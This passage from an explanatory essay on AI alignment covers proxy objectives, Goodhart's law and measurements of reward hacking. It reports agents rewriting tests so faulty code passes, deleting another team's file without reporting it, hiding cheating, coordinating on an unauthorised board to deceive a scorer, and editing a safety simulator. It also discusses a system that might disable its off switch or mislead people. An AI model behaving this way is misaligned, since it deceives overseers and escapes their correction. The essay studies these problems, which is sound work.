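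In the same essay, Yudkowsky came to think that the rules for agreement might make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first attempt, and that a sufficiently clear result should perhaps be able to rewrite everything. If the procedure corrects itself, the first version matters less. But different starting procedures may settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepted that possibility, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live.

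#### Who is included

The starting group helps decide who joins it later. Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of people now alive and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Animal suffering and people not yet born would therefore matter at first only as far as the starting group would come to care about them. Infants are in the starting group, but the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old may not include growing into an ordinary adult, so Yudkowsky rejected a version that gives each individual what that individual would want.

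He also asked what would happen if only 20% of people cared about fairness. The other 80% might vote to shut them out, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to rule it out in the design. When a questioner said that some rights shouldn't depend on a majority, he answered that the programmers would then be imposing their own list on the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The questioner could fairly reply that omitting the list is also the programmers' choice, and that a right against torture is unlikely to be one of the three he got wrong.

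### Agreeing on standards instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that aggregate preference is the wrong target even in principle, partly because survey answers may not measure what the designers want to add up. If users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, their answers are decent evidence of what would please them but poor evidence of whether the chatbot should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most judges don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their judgments will keep producing it.

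They also argue that optimising everyone's preferences together is computationally intractable, for the reasons economists have given against central planning, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. They think "a tyranny of creator values" is more likely. Intractability rules out an exact optimum but not a rough one, and a superintelligence could presumably plan much better than human central planners. The argument about incentives is harder to answer, because all the rules above depend on whoever sets the weights wanting to set them fairly.

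They propose instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, such as rules of the road for self-driving cars and norms of good assistance for assistants. People who disagree about what makes a good life can often agree on rules like these without ranking every possible future. But this works best in a world with many limited systems. A single superintelligence would make decisions that no existing standard covers. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using what those people would hypothetically agree to. The system would then have to predict a bargain between billions of people, and the outcome would depend on the bargaining positions it assumed.

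Großmann (2026) grants that following principles chosen by a fair process is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says that designers then have to define a fair process. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the economic idea of a principal, someone an agent acts for. An AI system usually has several principals, including its developer, its users and the people its decisions affect. It can serve the first two perfectly and still be misaligned with the third. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the software are the least able to correct it. He concludes that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs, and that affected people need ways to contest the answer. A fixed objective would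 end that process once the system starts running.

### Maximising people's power instead

In a proposal from 2025 the system doesn't infer what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have it increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. For each person h and each possible goal g, the system estimates V, the probability that h would achieve g if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for other people's behaviour. It then computes

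X = Σ V²

over all her possible goals, and her power in bits is log₂ X. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain results has X = 1 + 1 = 2, whereas someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1.

Because V is a probability, everybody's numbers run from 0 to 1, and no one can gain influence by having enormous utilities. The system still has to combine different people's power into one objective. Adding up bits would favour a world in which one person has 20 bits of power and another has none over a world in which each has 3. To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham's system tries to minimise the sum of 1/X. That sum is about 1 in the unequal world and ⅛ + ⅛ = 0.25 in the equal one, so the system prefers the equal world. The rule also protects a person's last choice between two things. Losing it raises her 1/X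 from ½ to 1, and no gain to another person who already has at least two options can make up for this, because that person's 1/X is at most ½ and can't fall to zero.

Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly because it gives that protection, so a moral judgement about inequality goes into the objective much as Freeman's ratio did. The list of goals contains another moral judgement, since being able to visit a dying parent counts for no more than being able to sit in a particular café, unless the visit opens up further options. The common scale from 0 to 1 makes people comparable by leaving out how much they care. Designers also have to decide who counts as human, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge could become an issue in large applications.

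They tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The experiment didn't test the rule for combining across people, because the grid had only one person.

From their analysis of simple situations, Heitzig and Potham also predict that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them to coordinate, and might disable its own off switch if it estimated that it was very helpful. They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because the system would produce them only when they increased aggregate human power. That defence works only if the formula captures what people value about having power, and many people would count the ability to switch the machine off as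 a large part of that.

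## What happens when an approximate objective is maximised

Each of these aggregation rules leaves out something people care about, and so would any other objective designers could finish specifying. An objective that stands in for the true one is a proxy objective. Someone who consulted the proxy only occasionally might do little harm, but a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest on it.

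Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, quotes Russell's warning about omitted variables. A system that optimises a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens when moving an omitted variable towards an extreme improves the score. Suppose a firm scores its routing software on parcels delivered per hour. The score doesn't include how fast the vans pass a school, but faster vans deliver more parcels, so the software picks the highest speed they can manage. It doesn't change the colour of the vans, which the score also omits, because repainting them delivers no extra parcels.

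Capping the score doesn't prevent this. In Soares's example, taken from Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Once the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure, which adds 0.0009 to the expected score. Flooding the floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom fetches the bucket. If Mickey had deducted even 0.01 for each extra bucket, the broom would have stopped by then.

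### A model of what gets left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model:

1. A list of L features describes the state of the world. People want more of each feature, so true utility U rises with every one of them.
2. Resources are limited. A cost function C also rises with every feature, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.
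3. The designers give the system a proxy that includes only J of the L features and rises with each of those.
4. The system moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the route it takes.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the proxy is as high as possible but some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. The system could reduce that feature slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

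Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the service starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The system might first move to 5 units of each, which raises the total to 20. But the proxy is highest with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, which lowers the total to 14.1.

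The proof assumes that the omitted features compete with the included ones for resources, but in reality some omitted features help the included ones. A system scored on how long people live would have a reason to keep the air clean even if its objective didn't mention air. It would have that reason only until it found a substitute that takes fewer resources, such as keeping everyone indoors with filtered air, and a more capable system would presumably find more substitutes.

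### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Driving a feature to its lower bound isn't always a disaster. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, uses a small example to ask when it is. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and the feasible states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designers use x alone as the proxy. If the world starts at (3, 3) and the system uses up the spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty, it takes this route:

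| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first, but by the end the system is giving up two units of beauty for the last quarter-unit of happiness. If the world had started at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, the system would still have finished at (4.25, 0), and people would have been slightly better off than at the start. In both cases, the final true value is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 lower than in the best feasible state. Neth points out that it would be worth giving up at most this much value to find the true objective and maximise that instead.

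Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition for harm called compactness. Roughly, the condition is that for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The condition holds exactly when every proxy that omits something can do unlimited damage, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth's example satisfies the condition. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would let it, because that would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would then be about −95.7.

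Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anyone is harmed. In the example, beauty can't fall below zero, so the world that starts at (2, 2) improves even though compactness holds. A NeurIPS referee reviewing *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made a similar point, summarising the theorem roughly as saying that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

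The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), the states keep the same ranking, but their values always lie between 0 and 1. The system takes the same route to the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) still end up with something they like less. But the condition fails because no state has a value below 0.

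Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best by true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today.

The first implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best state, and the second implies that it eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance gives the right answer for both starting points. The best total without beauty is 4.25. This is below the starting total of 6 at (3, 3), so the condition holds there, but above the starting total of 4 at (2, 2), so it fails there. Actual Balance also requires less of the utility function, which only has to rank states, not measure how much better one is than another.

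Once we know that omitted features fall to their lower bounds, Actual Balance comes close to stating the conclusion. It is useful for focusing the argument on whether the designers have left out anything so important that losing it would outweigh every possible gain. The width of neckties isn't that important, but breathable air or people's freedom to make their own choices plausibly is. Adding a feature to the proxy protects that feature, but any others still missing fall to their lower bounds, so designers can't judge their progress by the number of features they have included.

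All these results concern where the system ends up, not how fast it gets there. A weak optimiser might stop near (3.58, 3), having only made things better. Other people and events might also keep beauty from falling to zero, although Neth thinks it unwise to rely on that.

#### Two ways out, and what they assume

If the system had to leave every omitted feature unchanged, any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. From (3, 3) it would go to (3.58, 3) and stop. But to impose this constraint, the designers would have to identify everything they had left out, or find some general way of limiting the system's effects on the world.

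The alternative is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that requires. At (2, 3), more happiness takes half the resources that more beauty does, so people would have the system work on happiness. At (3, 2) they would switch it to beauty. If each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, and the system holds all other features constant, the world approaches the best state. As Neth points out, people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and they used a proxy because they couldn't do that. Changing the proxy also means giving up a fixed objective. If people know nothing about how the system will change the world, it might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, so the only way to guarantee that they lose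 nothing is to switch it off immediately.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which a measure stops working once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and omitting a feature is only one way to trigger them.

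In the regressional form, the measure is the true quantity plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for favourable noise. If ability and luck contribute equally to an exam result and both follow a bell curve, a student who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in ability. She is slightly weaker than her score suggested, but a college that admits her has still made a good choice. If luck occasionally adds an enormous number of points, however, the very highest scores among millions of candidates are nearly all due to luck, and selecting more strictly gains the college almost nothing.

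The extremal form occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. People who walk 8,000 steps a day tend to be healthier than people who walk 2,000, but someone forced to walk 100,000 would soon be injured. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are an example, because the recogniser's training data included nothing like them.

The causal form occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Children in homes full of books tend to read well, partly because their parents read. Delivering a thousand books to every house would greatly increase the number of books but improve children's reading far less.

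In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the measure. The voters who falsely ranked Y last to lower its Borda count did this. A teacher does it too by giving pupils the exam answers when the school bases teachers' pay on results.

The extremal form is especially worrying with an extremely capable maximiser, which can reach states far outside anything the designers checked. This can happen even if no one is hostile. Neth suggests that the model of omitted features also helps explain why correlations break down. Beauty and happiness may have risen together for centuries, but they stop doing so once a system finds that it can increase one by reducing the other.

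### Why almost no proxy is safe however hard the system optimises

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues examined whether designers could find a simpler objective that a system can raise by any means without doing worse on the true one. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. They proved that when the system can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

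Suppose the true reward for a cleaning robot is 2 for a day spent on the kitchen, 1 for a day on the bedroom and 0 for a day idle. The designers mistakenly set the kitchen reward to 1.9.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen on 51% of days, otherwise idle | 1.02 | 0.969 |

The second policy scores higher on the true reward and the first scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. This happens because expected reward is an average weighted by how the robot spends its time. The robot can vary those weights continuously by randomising, so if the relative sizes of the rewards differ at all between the proxy and the true reward, the two will rank some pair of policies differently.

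A robot that maximises this proxy still cleans the kitchen every day, which is the best policy by the true reward. Unhackability is a very demanding standard because it forbids even a tiny reversal between two policies that the system may never consider. It is much easier to meet if the system chooses from a finite list of policies. If the robot could only clean the same room every day or stay idle, the proxy would rank its three options correctly, and Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for finite lists. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that maximising a proxy ends badly, but it does mean that designers can't rely on the form of the proxy to make it safe and would need some knowledge of which policies the system will find.

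### What researchers have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they let one large scoring model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. In one of their methods, the system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the results closely fitted

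true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger proxies trained on more data did better.

Researchers later found ways to reduce the damage. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several scoring models and judged each answer cautiously, for example by its lowest score. This nearly eliminated the decline when the system picked the best of many answers. In reinforcement learning, it did so when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that some failures remained because all the scoring models made the same mistakes. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline but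 gives up some possible improvement. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate scoring model.

#### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Recent evidence comes mostly from AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Reward hacking in this setting means scoring highly in a way the designers didn't want, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted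 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The request to free up space didn't mention the other team, much as the broom's score didn't include the floor.

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. An earlier test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

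GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test despite being among the strongest models available. Greater capability therefore does not always lead to more cheating, and developers can evidently reduce cheating without making a model less capable. A low score is weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user.

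The way people describe success also affects how agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A superintelligence that delegated work to many copies of itself might therefore spread a loophole quickly, although it would presumably coordinate them differently from the agents in these experiments.

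OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, as a side effect of pursuing points in a cybersecurity benchmark. LeCun blamed the attack on bad sandboxes. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

#### A production training run

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how a real training run changed a model's response to its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

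A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

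| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 other coding tests, the grader preferred one harmless style and the users or leadership preferred another, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model chose the grader's style more often as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was only between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that training had simply made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

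The increase varied from test to test, and the versions that Højmark and colleagues examined lacked the safety training that normally precedes release. The preferences in the documents were also artificial. Even so, a grader is a proxy for what developers want, and on these tasks more training against graders made the model more likely to follow the proxy when the two conflicted. These results don't settle whether the model had come to value reward for its own sake.

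#### From these systems to a far more capable one

None of these agents is a maximiser in the sense of Neth's example. They usually stop when they think a task is finished, and how often they cheat depends on their training. Nobody can use a rate of 0.8% or 62.8% to calculate how a superintelligence with a fixed objective would behave. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula doesn't extend to a superintelligence either, because it describes a limited range of optimisation on one kind of task.

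The experiments show that capable systems find the gap between a stated objective and the intended one without anyone pointing it out, and sometimes exploit it even when they can describe what their developers wanted. Understanding people well would therefore probably not be enough to stop a superintelligence from exploiting such gaps.

In each of these studies, the researchers also had a better measure than the one the system was trying to raise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had the larger scoring model, and Gray Swan's staff knew what counted as cheating in their own scenarios. Designers who use a proxy because they can't measure the true objective have no such measure. In Neth's example, they would see happiness rise from 3 to 3.58 and correctly conclude that the system was helping. When happiness then rose to 4.25, they couldn't see from their measurements that beauty was disappearing.

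## How exact the objective would have to be

Designers who can't measure the true objective need to know beforehand how much error in their proxy they can tolerate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which a small error causes only a small loss. If every policy's proxy score is within ε of its true value, then the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the best policy has a true value of 0.90. Its proxy score is at least 0.85, so the highest proxy score is also at least 0.85, and the policy with that score has a true value of at least 0.80.

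The condition covers every policy the system could adopt, including ones nobody has imagined. The guarantee doesn't hold if the error is small only in the cases designers have tested, or only on average.

### One wrong value

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong when errors are rare instead of small. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and people give each state a value from 0 to 1. The system optimises a proxy for these values. Before releasing the system, researchers can ensure that the proxy differs from people's values in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it harder and harder eventually brings the world to the state that people like least.

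If people regard no state as perfect (worth exactly 1), a catastrophic proxy passes the researchers' test whenever β is at least 1/|X|. One such proxy matches people's own values for every state except the worst, which it values at 1. This proxy makes only one error, and an error rate below 1/|X| would allow none.

In Cross and colleagues' example, a system controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching:

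| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Two switches have four possible settings, and the system is right about three of them but still crashes the trains. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so researchers would have to get the error rate below one in a million.

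People who are easier to please can tolerate more errors. If they value some states at 1, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those as well as the worst one. With 100,000 perfect states in a million, that takes an error rate of just over 10%. (At lower rates the worst state can still tie with the perfect ones, and which of them the system picks then depends on how it breaks ties.)

Two other versions of the model are closer to real life. In one, the states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box, and the researchers ignore any disagreement smaller than some tolerance. However strict they make the tolerance and the error rate, there is a catastrophic proxy that follows people's values almost everywhere but has a spike above the worst state. The spike is so thin that random tests would hardly ever hit it.

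The other version builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features, but its proxy rises with everything people care about and can be wrong only about how to trade one thing against another. Even so, any state in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse can result from optimizing some proxy of this kind. A restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

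The trade-off error needed to cause a bad outcome varies by case. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a proxy that gives beauty half its proper weight leads to a state worth 6.47, slightly below the best possible 6.64. If the proxy gives beauty a twentieth of its proper weight, the system goes to the same corner as if the designers had left beauty out.

#### How likely such a proxy is

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede this, describing their spiked proxy as not particularly natural and saying they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophic proxy, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. There is some evidence that trained networks favour simple functions, which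 should make isolated spikes less common, but nobody has used this to estimate that probability.

The accuracy required could vary enormously. Suppose training gets one railway setting wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest value only if it is the setting chosen and its new value exceeds 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. Now suppose a world has a million states, none worth more than 0.9, and training gives 1% of them random values in the same way. Some of those 10,000 values will almost certainly exceed 0.999. The system therefore pursues one of the wrongly valued states, and the result is as good or bad as a state chosen at random. Real errors are surely less random, since similar states tend to share them.

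### Counting the bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens on average, and they measure exactness by information instead of error rates. Their model works like this:

1. The true objective gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The system doesn't know these values, so the model treats them as random.
2. The designers give the system a proxy before it learns anything about its environment.
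3. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy value.

The mutual information between the proxy and the true objective is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designers convey everything they know about the true objective in a message of k bits, the proxy can't contain more than k bits of information about it. The message could be a formula or a set of human judgements for the system to learn from.

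Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best result we can expect from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best result we can expect from expertly maximising an objective chosen with the same lack of knowledge. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into whatever disordered scene made that output highest. Damage on that scale takes skill, so V̄ should be far below V₀.

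Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value that results from maximising the uninformed objective. If the threshold is near the top of that range, a result only slightly worse than the robot on the floor can count as a "catastrophe".

The theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain if the system is to reach the threshold:

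bits ≥ (1 / A) × KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(B)), with B = V̄ + σ̄/2

A is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. To find an outcome's attainability, take the best chance that a system with full knowledge of its environment would have of bringing it about, and average this over the environments it might be in. The KL term measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability V† is from one that lands heads with probability B:

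V† log₂(V†/B) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − B))

#### Why the two factors multiply

Their toy case has an infinite list of outcomes. Each is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and a safe outcome is worth 1 while an unsafe one is worth 0. Each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million sets. The environment will make only one set available, and the designers don't know which one when they write the proxy. The system will choose the outcome in that set that the proxy ranks highest.

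To get a safe outcome half the time, the designers need the option the proxy ranks highest to be safe in about half of the piles. An option chosen without any information about the pile is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the pile, which is the KL term. Information about one pile doesn't help with any other, so a million piles take at least 2.33 million bits. Concentrating on some of the piles doesn't reduce the total, because making sure of half of them and leaving the rest to chance takes about 3.3 bits per pile on average.

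In the toy model, we assume that a system acting at random reaches safe outcomes more often than one choosing blindly among outcomes. If random policies are safe 60% of the time, an untrained machine would meet a threshold of 0.5.

#### What "prohibitive" depends on

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. But 2.33 million bits is under 300 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of a short novel. If people supplied it by comparing pairs of outcomes, at one bit per comparison at most, they would have to make at least 2.33 million comparisons, which a large company could pay for. The bound becomes prohibitive only when A or B is far smaller. With V† at 0.5, it varies as follows:

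| B | Highest attainability, A | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| One in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | One in a million | A million terabytes |

They argue that the true figures are extreme, using the example of an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An outcome here is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. Any particular record is so unlikely to be attainable that the designers would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of them. The full plan might therefore take up millions or billions of terabytes.

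The terabyte figure is the weaker half of this argument. The KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long an outcome takes to describe. If one in a trillion outcomes is safe, 40 bits are enough to pick one out. The term reaches a terabyte only with the absurd-looking value of B in the last row. That value might be correct for raw records, because nearly every possible string of data is meaningless static that no working grid would produce, but designers could rule out static with one short instruction.

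Tiny attainabilities are much more plausible. If the record includes 40 coin tosses that the system can't influence, no single record has more than about a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming true. With 100 tosses, the bound exceeds 10³⁰ bits. But nobody cares how the coins land, and the designers could specify that in one sentence.

#### If values follow patterns

Short instructions don't help in the theorem because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. A system that learned that people hate one blackout would learn nothing about the next. (The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.) Real values have patterns, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same value for every outcome in a group and independent values across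 groups. The formula stays the same, except that A is now the highest attainability of any group.

They expect this to make little difference. They suppose that in a world without chance, similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, so a group is no easier to attain than any one of its members. They call this an extreme assumption, and it leaves out cases like the coin tosses, where similar outcomes are attainable in different environments. Suppose a group called "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" contains a million records, each attainable in a different one of a million equally likely environments. Each record has an attainability of one in a million, but the group has an attainability of 1, and the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. One such group is enough to lower the bound this far, because the formula uses the highest attainability.

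The theorem gives only the amount of information that is necessary, so a bound of two bits wouldn't show that a safe objective is easy to write. People may disagree with a simple description of their values in many separate ways. But we don't know how much information human values contain after accounting for all their patterns, so calling the amount "prohibitive" is an assumption.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

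*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Designers would give each one its own measure of loss, range of situations and acceptable level of loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far its everyday driving differs from people's, and another might limit how often it crashes in hazardous situations. Once the car meets a requirement, it gets no credit for doing better, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for crashes.

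A threshold of this kind would have stopped Mickey's broom. If the objective requires only a 99% chance that the cauldron is full, a broom that is 99.9% sure has no reason to fetch another bucket.

The designers train the system on some requirements and test it on others from the same population, so alignment depends on whether success generalises from the first set to the second. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing is needed. For example, testing 922 fresh requirements on 139 new examples each takes about 128,000 examples in total. With losses measured from 0 to 1, a system that violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.05 would then have at most a 1% chance of passing every test.

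That is feasible, and it doesn't require anyone to write down the whole true objective. But a system that passes may still violate nearly 1% of the requirements, and the test doesn't limit how disastrous those violations are. The test would also very probably miss a thin spike. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't settle how to choose requirements that represent people's intentions, or when training on some requirements will carry over to others.

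### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The information bound applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. They call an objective deontological if it depends on the system's actions instead, as in imitation. Designers who judge outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but to judge actions they need a person, or a model of a person, who can recognise a good step. A system judged this way therefore has to forgo plans that nobody can follow.

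In the energy grid example, the agent's objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A rule against editing the simulator would block the second step even if no outcome measure detected the edit. But Marklund and colleagues note that although designers can usually patch any one failure once they know about it, there are too many possible failures to list.

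Objectives that judge actions can also be inaccurate where it matters most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a car that is trained to predict human driving and gives a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard. Suppose the hazard appears in one situation in 10,000 and people always avoid it. The log score used for imitation penalizes the mistake by 0.69 each time the hazard appears, but by only 0.00007 on average across all situations. A slightly better prediction of how people drift within a wide lane would outweigh that. A perfect imitator wouldn't have this problem, but training produces only an approximate one.

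### Optimising less

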